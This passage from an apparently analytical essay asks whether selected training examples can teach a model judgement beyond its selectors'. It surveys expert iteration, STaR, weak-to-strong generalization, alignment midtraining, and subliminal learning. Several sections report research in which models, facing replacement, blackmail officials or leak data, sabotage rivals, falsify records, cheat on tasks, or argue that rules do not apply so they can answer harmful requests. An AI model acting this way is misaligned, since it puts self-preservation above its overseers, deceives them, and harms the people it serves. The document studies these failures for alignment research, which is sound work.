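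Training on a thousand examples relied on a great deal of other people's judgement, and the competence itself came from several sources. People wrote the pretraining text, and developers chose which text to include. That choice probably accounts for much of the 47-point difference between the two Qwen models. The model that both groups used in 2025 had also already been trained to follow instructions. The traces came from stronger models, and according to Muennighoff and colleagues, DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on millions of samples.

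The advice team can rely on such judgement without supplying it, so the objection no longer shows that the team must already know everything it wants the model to know. But the team's examples can only draw on judgement the model already has. Ye and colleagues could test for existing ability by giving two models the same problems and marking the answers, but testing a model's judgement about a colleague who steals for a sick child requires someone who can recognise good judgement.

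## Can selectors train a system to do better than they can?

Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can easily check a completed grid, even one they couldn't have solved. If people can also recognise good advice they couldn't have given, the team could train a model to give better advice than any of its members. Premise 4 of the circularity objection, that judging the replies correctly takes the competence the model is meant to gain, would then be false. Researchers call this difference in difficulty between producing and checking an answer the generation-verification gap, and several training methods depend on it.

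### A loop that needs only the rules or the answers

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, taught a program to play Hex with a method they call expert iteration. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two opposite edges of the board. The program repeats four steps:

1. Sample. A neural network plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
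2. Check. From each position, a tree search plays out thousands of possible continuations to the end and counts which moves lead to wins.
3. Keep. The program records each position with the moves that the search favoured.
4. Retrain. The network learns to predict those moves by behaviour cloning, and then guides the next search towards promising moves.

The checker only has to determine which moves are legal and who has won, so the people who set it up need not play Hex well. In an early test, a network trained to imitate plain search played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Search guided by the same network beat plain search in 97% of games, whereas plain search with twice as many simulated games beat the original version only 56% of the time. As training went on, networks playing without search overtook the search programs used to train earlier networks.

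The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. Anthony and colleagues used a small board and could not obtain the newest, stronger version of MoHex, but they had clearly trained a player far better than the search they started with.

An answer key can select examples in place of the rules of a game. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter language model about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and kept the result without the hint. They then trained the original model on everything they had kept,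 used the new version to write the next batch, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training on the correct answers without reasoning gave 60.0%. On GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. Modern models score far higher, but the same basic method is still used. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training in which a model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and earns a reward if the answer is correct or matches a reference.

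Checking answers against a key doesn't test whether the reasoning behind them was sound. CommonsenseQA gives five options per question. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 40% + 60%/5 = 52% right, and 12 of every 52 answers that pass, or 23%, are guesses. With two options, it gets 70% right, and 43% of those answers are guesses. Zelikman and colleagues name this as a limit of their method and leave open how to filter out the bad reasoning. If the advice team had an answer key, its questions would often have only two options, such as reporting the colleague or not, and half of the thoughtless replies would pass.

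Somebody also has to write the answer key. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the choices include both an airport and a train station. The official answer is the train station, so the loop would discard good reasoning that ended at the airport.

The learner must also succeed sometimes before it can improve. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on sums. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs* makes the same point about a recent method that rewards a model for the probability it gives to the reference answer. If that probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing.

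### How much easier checking is

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the advantage of checking by having language models grade their own answers. They defined the gap as

gap = (average quality of the kept outputs) − (average quality of all outputs)

In the earlier example, one round of selection raised the share of good replies from 30% to 63%, a gain of 33 percentage points. Selection produces a gain whenever the selector's decisions correlate positively with true quality.

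They had models of many sizes answer each question 128 times, grade the answers and keep the best-graded ones. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from this, although they got some answers right. For larger models, the gain, measured as a share of the improvement still possible, grew with the computing power used in pretraining, at least with the more reliable ways of grading. There was hardly any gain at any size on trivia questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer, such as who won a battle, has no way to check its guess. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41.5% of the trivia questions correctly, and selecting its best-graded answers added 0.3 percentage points.

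The same model solved 8.8% of four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, and selection raised that by 17 percentage points. But a version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing, even when it was given the rules for checking. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that the smaller models had probably seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked Sudokus. So whether checking is easier than solving depends on the checker as well as the task.

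They also had models check one another. The gap grew with a better checker and shrank with a better producer, whose remaining mistakes were harder to find. A small model checking a larger one did not reliably help, which suggests that selectors may struggle to keep improving a learner that has overtaken them. When a model repeatedly graded itself, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Its typical answer improved, but it became less likely to get at least one of many attempts right, perhaps because it kept rejecting correct but unusual answers.

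Developers can train a language model directly on people's comparisons between outputs, or they can first train a reward model on those comparisons and use it to train the language model. The second approach usually works better, which is puzzling because it uses no additional human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the gap to explain why. They compared the two approaches on summaries of online posts, with the same data, starting model and training method. Using a reward model raised the rate at which GPT-4o preferred the summaries by 10 to 12 percentage points.

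Their explanation is that telling a good summary from a bad one is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn it from fewer comparisons. They found that a much smaller reward model could pick the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the model that wrote them. They then tested two cases in which writing was little harder than judging. When the summaries had to be two words long, the advantage fell to about 1 point. When they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular reference summary, it vanished. A judge using that score has to know the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The researchers tested five rival explanations and found evidence against each as a complete account, but they present their own only as the one that best withstood testing.

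Checking trivia or the reference summary requires already having the answer, and checking advice partly does too. A reader who doesn't know what to tell the woman can still see that a reply contradicts itself or misstates what she wrote. But to notice an omission, the reader has to think of the missing point. Reading five drafts side by side makes that easier, because another draft may mention it.

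### Rankings that point beyond the best example

Selectors who can only say which of two examples is better may still train a learner to outperform every example. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, do this with T-REX, a method that learns a reward for each situation from ranked recordings. In its model, a recording with a higher total reward is more likely to rank above another, by the same formula that Ferbach and colleagues used for a selector picking between outputs. T-REX adjusts the rewards to make the actual rankings as probable as possible. A learner then trains by reinforcement learning to earn as much of this reward as it can.

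Suppose a simulated robot falls after one metre in the worst recording, two in the next and three in the best. Behaviour cloning on the best recording would produce a robot that covers about three metres. A reward for moving forward explains the ranking and keeps rising after three metres, so a robot trained to maximise it may go much further.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using recordings of a partly trained program's play, ranked by their true scores. The learner beat the best recording in seven games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 against the best recording's 32, and in the driving game Enduro, 587 against 84. But in Hero it scored zero, while the best recording scored 13,235. When the recordings came from human novices, the learner beat the best one in three of five games.

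A ranking may fit several rewards, and the method can pick the wrong one. The robot that went further also stayed upright longer, so a reward for not falling over would also explain the ranking, and the robot could earn it by standing still. Something similar happened in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long, close games over winning. Likewise, if the advice team's better replies are also its warmer ones, a learner may infer a reward for warmth and send the woman pages of sympathy instead of good advice.

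The people who rank the recordings don't have to be able to play. Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare the Atari recordings in pairs and took the most common of six verdicts on each pair. These verdicts agreed with the true scores 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but the learner still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a simulated robot task with random ranking errors, the method worked well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

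In a follow-up method called D-REX, Brown, Goo and Niekum did without human rankings. They cloned the demonstrations, added increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumed that more noise meant worse performance. That assumption is safe for driving. It would also hold for written advice, since random words make any letter worse, but the resulting ranking would mostly reflect grammar rather than the quality of the advice.

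### Averaging many fallible experts

A learner can also improve on its teachers when it has many of them and they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that outperforms the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that plain imitation cannot achieve this if each expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. A perfect imitator of k experts gives answer y to question x with the average of their probabilities:

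f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

Its average reward is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

The result changes at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable answer nearly every time. Suppose half of the letters are about money and half about family, and each letter has four possible recommendations. One counsellor always gives the best recommendation about money and picks at random about family, while the other does the reverse. Each is right on 62.5% of letters. On a family letter, the imitator gives the best recommendation a probability of (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%. If it samples from these probabilities, it does no better than either counsellor. If it always takes the most probable recommendation, it is right every time. This is in effect a vote between the counsellors, and the best recommendation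 wins because the random picks are spread evenly across all four options.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating, and estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that their blunders differ. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers found that the effect depends on diverse data, and they link this failure to a lack of diversity.

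Voting among the advice team's readers works on the same principle. Suppose each reader judges a reply correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three readers is then correct 78.4% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

Suppose instead that the readers share a blind spot and are all wrong about the same 20% of replies. On the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The table gives the chance of a correct majority in each case.

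| Readers | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Adding more readers can't raise accuracy above 80%, because they all make the same mistake on the remaining replies. Low temperature can even do harm when most people are wrong. If 60% of counsellors would tell the woman to keep quiet and 40% would give the best advice, which is to speak up, an imitator that samples from their answers gives the best advice 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common answer never gives it.

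### Strong learners with weak teachers

A pretrained model may be able to correct a single poor teacher because of what it already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then computed

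share of the gap recovered = (strong learner − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the learner scores 75%, and the same strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the learner has recovered half of the gap.

The strong learners usually outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered nearly 80% of the gap, performing close to the level of GPT-3.5. This required adding a term to the loss that reinforced GPT-4's confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels. On reward modelling, the task closest to choosing advice, the learner had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and it typically recovered only about 10% of the gap.

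The strong model probably succeeded because the labels, though often wrong, were right often enough to point to a distinction it had already learned. Similarly, a thousand worked solutions brought out mathematical ability that a model had gained in pretraining. But a learner that fits the labels too closely will also learn the teacher's mistakes.

Later theory makes these limits more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and concludes that the weak teacher must generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning it is right about as often as its confidence implies. The paper also warns against training too long on weak labels. For tasks where the model predicts a quantity, it proves that under certain assumptions the strong model beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a strong model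 that reproduces every label has no guaranteed advantage.

Burns and colleagues point out that people may be a harder case as supervisors than GPT-2. A model pretrained on human writing has seen many human errors, so it may reproduce them more easily than a small model's mistakes. If labellers consistently excuse liars who charm them, the strong model can learn to excuse charming liars too.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

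Premise 4 is false for Hex, where a program that knew only the rules trained a strong player, and for the Atari rankings, whose judges may never have played. A selector without the full competence can still use rankings, votes or weak labels to produce a learner better than its sources, provided the selector's errors are not systematic. Scattered errors cancel in a vote and give a learned reward or a strong model no consistent pattern to follow. Systematic errors do give it a pattern to follow, and they compound when selection is repeated.

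In chess or Hex, a systematic error eventually loses games, so somebody can notice and correct it. The advice team has no final score, and it cannot check a moral adviser's record without making moral judgements, as the discussion of Goldman's novices showed. Agreement among its readers would be a misleading test of reliability, because a shared blind spot can raise it. In the voting example, two readers with independent errors agree on 58% of replies, while two who share the blind spot agree on 82.5%. Yet a panel of eleven readers who share the blind spot does considerably worse than a panel of eleven with independent errors.

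Moral errors are also especially likely to be shared, as Kotsonis's example of slavery in classical Athens suggests. Suppose a team there is choosing replies to a man who asks how to punish a slave who ran away. Its readers might rank merciful replies above cruel ones, and a reward that fit this ranking might, with luck, score a reply telling him to free the slave higher still. But if a draft said that, most of the readers would probably rank it near the bottom, and recruiting more Athenians would not change the result. A strong model pretrained on everything written in Athens might have learned the argument against slavery, since Aristotle mentions people who thought it contrary to nature, but training on the team's labels would teach the model to reject it.

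The team can reduce the risk by recruiting readers from different countries, religions and walks of life, who are less likely to share blind spots. It would still have to decide what to do when they disagree. A vote would be reasonable if the disagreement came from scattered mistakes, but sometimes only the one reader who objects will have noticed what is wrong.

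## Do learners take up reasons or only conduct?

Suppose the advice team has fixed its mistakes and all hundred of its replies are good. The model will still have to answer letters unlike those in the examples, and the hundred replies fit more than one idea of what makes a reply good.

In all hundred replies, for instance, the honest course might also be the one that protects the letter-writer from blame. The reply to the woman with the dishonest colleague tells her to speak to him and then, if he does nothing, to the firm. That is honest, and it also protects her if someone finds out that she knew. A model that had learned to recommend honesty would write such replies, and so would a model that had learned to recommend whatever keeps the letter-writer out of trouble. If a nurse then writes that she gave a patient the wrong dose, that the patient seems well and that nobody noticed, the first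 model would recommend reporting the mistake and the second would recommend keeping quiet.

The evidence fits more than one hypothesis, which philosophers call underdetermination. Behaviour cloning can't distinguish the two models if both give the demonstrated words the same probability, because its loss depends only on that probability. Something besides the examples has to determine how the model handles new cases, as it did for Wittgenstein's pupil. The team could add the nurse's letter with a good reply, but only if somebody had thought of the rival principle. Other rivals would remain, such as "be honest about medical matters and otherwise stay out of trouble".

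The team could also include its reasons in the replies. A reply that tells the woman to speak up because the firm is entitled to know where its money goes is consistent with fewer principles than one that only tells her to speak up. But a model might learn to write such reasons without acting on them.

### Explaining the principle before showing the conduct

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried first teaching a model the reasons for its intended behaviour. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained it on machine-written documents that discuss its model specification, a document like Anthropic's constitution. The machine-written documents were ordinary text, like the web pages used in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of an assistant that behaves as specified.

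The researchers began with a toy case about cheese. The demonstrations expressed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specifications, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

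Documents in praise of America might make a model pro-American without any help from the cheese. Li and colleagues report that the documents alone had a weaker effect than documents and demonstrations together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined this more closely by repeating the experiment on six models, although they had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. If T is the strength of the value in the trained model, they asked whether

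T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 40% to 60%, whether or not the model also trains on the cheese examples. The sum is then 60 − 40 − 60 + 40 = 0, and the documents have not changed what the model learned from the cheese examples. Of the twelve sums, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly above zero, one was marginally above zero, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's sums were 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability. Written reasons can therefore determine how a model extends an ambiguous set of examples, but in models of this size they do so unreliably.

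Li and colleagues also ran a more serious test, called agentic misalignment, in which the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking the company's data. In their specification for this test, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with little information about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, without email or other tools.

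| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

This result has held up better than the one about cheese. Baines and colleagues measured 3% and 11% for the published models from the last row, and 6% and 11% for models they trained themselves.

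The advantage of training on the documents may shrink as demonstrations are added. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models also trained on the documents did better at every size, often matching models trained on ten to sixty times as many demonstrations without them. But on Qwen3, a large enough set of demonstrations with written reasoning brought misconduct close to zero without the documents. Either the documents were unnecessary by then, or the test was too easy to show a difference.

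The researchers also tested which part of a specification helps. One version contained five bare rules. A second added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and a third, of the same length as the second, split each rule into many detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, so some of the benefit of explanations may come from the added detail. The additions differed more in how well they prevented what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a rule to excuse breaking it. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

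### Refusing the bait and explaining the refusal

Kutasov and colleagues compared conduct and reasons within the demonstrations. They generated situations much like the test, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. Training on transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option removed only about a third of the misconduct. They also tried choosing transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its preference training, but this worked even less well. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about good conduct in such situations.

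For the next set of transcripts, the researchers added an instruction telling the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, to oppose deception, and to object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. These answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. In one, the assistant considers whether to falsify performance records, accepts that the comparison it faces is unfair, and decides to say so through the proper channels. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%.

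| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Bait refused, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Bait refused with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Bait refused with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

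Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference between the second and third rows, since the researchers found similar results when they cut several sets to 8,000 transcripts each. But the comparison doesn't fully separate reasons from conduct. An assistant that objects through the proper channels also behaves better than one that declines to cheat and gets on with its work. When Claude rewrote the advice with the constitution in view, it may have improved the recommendations as well as the explanations. A cleaner experiment would keep every recommendation the same and delete only the explanations.

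In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automated response once left 47,000 customers without power. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused that outage, and suggests letting easily reversible measures go ahead at once while still requiring a person's approval for more disruptive ones. A model trained on 3 million tokens of such conversations behaved as well in the email test as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

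Training on the advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test had reduced misconduct in the test without improving the audit much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such near-copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if near-copies mainly taught the right act in familiar circumstances and the advice taught something more general.

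### What the tests measure

A model can give excellent moral advice and still behave badly when it acts for itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from every developer in the original study of agentic misalignment sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets, although they did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement. The email test is useful here because it measures conduct. However, its companies are fictional, and Kutasov and colleagues used only three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Another limit is that Anthropic wrote the constitution, made the training data and ran the evaluations.

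The scenarios have since become too well known to test new models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried two of them on current models from four vendors, and none of the models took the harmful action. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models whose pretraining had finished before the scenarios were published. They do not claim that a model that scores zero is safe, or that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They also say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

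Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash in *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. Researchers listed the traits they wanted and trained the model on documents about a Gemini with those traits, on single exchanges that displayed them, or on both. The exchanges improved its behaviour on all four safety tests, including the email test and long conversations with a simulated patient who has delusions. The documents helped on most of the tests, though for many weeks they had not helped. This supports the claim that single conversations about difficult situations can improve conduct in different ones. It doesn't show whether the reasons in the exchanges caused the improvement, because the team did not compare exchanges with and without them.

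The Gemini team also ran into underdetermination by accident. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was sensible by itself, but all of them also fitted the rule "always ask for clarification", and the trained model asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Adding reasons doesn't always help. In a task about matching people's values in several languages, *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) reports a score of 0.776 after training on answers alone and 0.759 after training on answers with short explanations. The difference is small, and the explanations may not have been good, since a model with only 8 billion parameters wrote them.

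### Reasons stated and not followed

Anthropic's conclusion is harder to square with experiments in which later training conflicts with the principle. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation, and another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both groups on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. When the charter and the price later favoured different crews, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second group chose by price 92% of the time. This first result agrees with Li and colleagues' cheese experiment.

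Then the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even after training on 190 million tokens of documents. The price model's rate fell to 46%. The 164 demonstrations had this much effect because they were the only ones that gave evidence about which motive was right, while the other 98% fitted both.

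In conversation, the charter model still knew the charter's clauses and spoke up for them about as often as before, so a team that interviewed it about good advice would have missed the change. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning, again using cases in which both motives led to the same choice. While thinking, the model often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew.

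If two in every hundred of the advice team's replies tell the writer to protect herself at the cost of honesty, and the other 98 fit both principles, those two may decide what the model tells the nurse. The team can't count on the tolerance for errors seen in mathematics, where models learned a good deal from worked solutions with wrong answers. Documents offer some protection. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the training data for the email test bad examples, misconduct by Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% if it had read the documents, and reached 65% if it had not. At 20% bad examples, the model that had read the documents was back at the level of ordinary instruction tuning.

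The researchers also tested whether documents can help a model apply rules that its demonstrations don't cover. The demonstrations used only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about all seven raised the rate at which the larger model applied the other two from 19% to 53%, and the smaller model's rate from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses. In a second setting, an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made models follow the remaining rules less often than before. A description of a principle seems to work best when it comes with examples of its use, which is roughly Kant's view of examples and judgement.

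Even training that doesn't oppose the principle can weaken it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents meant to instil concern for animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported early results with a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that choose well, including their reasons for not choosing otherwise, and a second copy on similar texts about AIs that choose badly. After reasoning training, the two copies still answered multiple-choice questions about such situations differently, but when acting as agents, they behaved no differently on average from a model trained on neither set. However, the texts described fictional scenarios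 and didn't specify how the model itself should behave, and the model had no other safety training for them to reinforce.

Kutasov and colleagues found, by contrast, that the effect of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Together, the experiments suggest that written reasons help most when later training is consistent with them.

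Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the opposite case and also asked whether the reason for a rule matters. Roger works at Anthropic. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, one of which was to avoid serious harm. The first constitution gave no reason for the rules, the second said they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems.

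All three models learned to answer the disguised requests, and the reason given for the rules made little difference. Halfway through training, they gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without a constitution, but by the end the rates were about the same. The constitutions changed what the models wrote before answering. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without a constitution after the same training. One such argument was that a blade was "just a small weapon", and another was that fraud with stolen credit cards was acceptable because nobody would be physically hurt.

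This is policy misuse, which explanations had nearly eliminated in Li and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ partly because of the reasons themselves. In the constitution based on loyalty, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason is a poor guide to which requests are harmful, and a model that had learned it perfectly might still help with a small crime. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one model and trained it once on each constitution. Their result shows that training can teach a model to cite a rule and its reason while getting round both, but it doesn't show that good reasons are useless.

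The constitutions still had some effect elsewhere. After different training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models with a constitution cheated on a set of written tasks about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

### More judgement in the examples

On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle distinguished a learner who knows which acts are good from one who also knows why. These experiments cannot establish that a model knows why, but they do show that examples made with the reasons in mind can produce better conduct in unfamiliar situations than examples that show only the same refusal, at least when later training doesn't contradict them.

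The results favour the competence reading of the circularity objection, which holds that choosing good examples takes good judgement about the matters being taught. Checking whether an assistant misbehaved when a test tempted it to requires very little moral judgement, and the transcripts chosen that way helped little. The preference model, which apparently lacked judgement about these situations, chose even worse ones. The biggest improvement came when Claude reconsidered each piece of advice against a long written account of good conduct. The better data took more judgement to make, and much of that judgement came from the people who had written the constitution.

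The results don't support the theory reading, which holds that the selector needs a full theory of goodness. Claude's constitution leaves room for ambiguous cases and does not directly discuss the situations in the email test. The selector also didn't need to already behave as the learner was meant to. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the advice, though it had misbehaved in 22% of the tests before training on that advice. Given the relevant passage, it could improve a reply to somebody else's dilemma, although it did not reliably act on the same principles in its own.

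The advice team could copy the method by writing down what it thinks good advice is and revising all hundred replies against that document. It would then have to get the document right as well. If the team had included its guideline about respecting the letter-writer's own decision but left out the exception for third parties, the revision would have made the reply to the gambling father more respectful of his plan and added a well-argued paragraph justifying that respect.

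## What can selected outputs pass on unseen?

Even if the team's document is right and all hundred of its replies are good, the model may learn something from them that a careful reader would miss. Suppose the person who set up the drafting told the original model to write replies that would make people write in again, and the team doesn't know this. The team's readers throw out every draft that tries to get another letter, and the hundred they keep are honest and kind. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a model trained on those hundred might still learn to keep people writing in.

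### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can acquire another's preferences from lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
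3. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction about cats, then ask for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher's trait was a tendency to misbehave.

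van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians. After training on lists from a teacher with an instruction to love Donald Trump, a small Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers. A control student, trained on lists from a model without the instruction, named him in about 0.06%. Reading the lists would not have warned anyone. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, its AUROC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Stricter filtering may not help either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the effect in code, even after the researchers removed every sample containing the word "cat" and used another model to look for subtler references.

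Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d, which gives it a trait. Let J record how each output responds to a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jd, even on inputs unrelated to the trait. In simplified form, the student's first step towards matching those outputs is a multiple of JᵀJd, and its movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

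d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the first step never takes the student away from the teacher. It takes the student closer whenever the trait has changed the outputs. The shared starting point matters because J is specific to those parameters. In an unrelated model, matching the same outputs could move the parameters in a direction that has nothing to do with the trait.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment showing that a student network can pick up a trait from training inputs that have little in common with it. A small network learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has a few extra outputs that receive no training of their own. A student with the same starting parameters is trained only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits without having seen a digit or a label.

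The theorem guarantees only the first step, near the shared starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests later steps in the digit experiment and attributes the student's learning to updates that continued to point partly in the teacher's direction. The theorem also does not directly cover the teacher that loves cats, which has the same parameters as its student and differs only in its instruction.

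With instructed teachers, the effect is uneven. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a Ministral model, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of such settings. That may be right for preferences in small open models, but Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, and Nief and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes those.

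### Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged cheating

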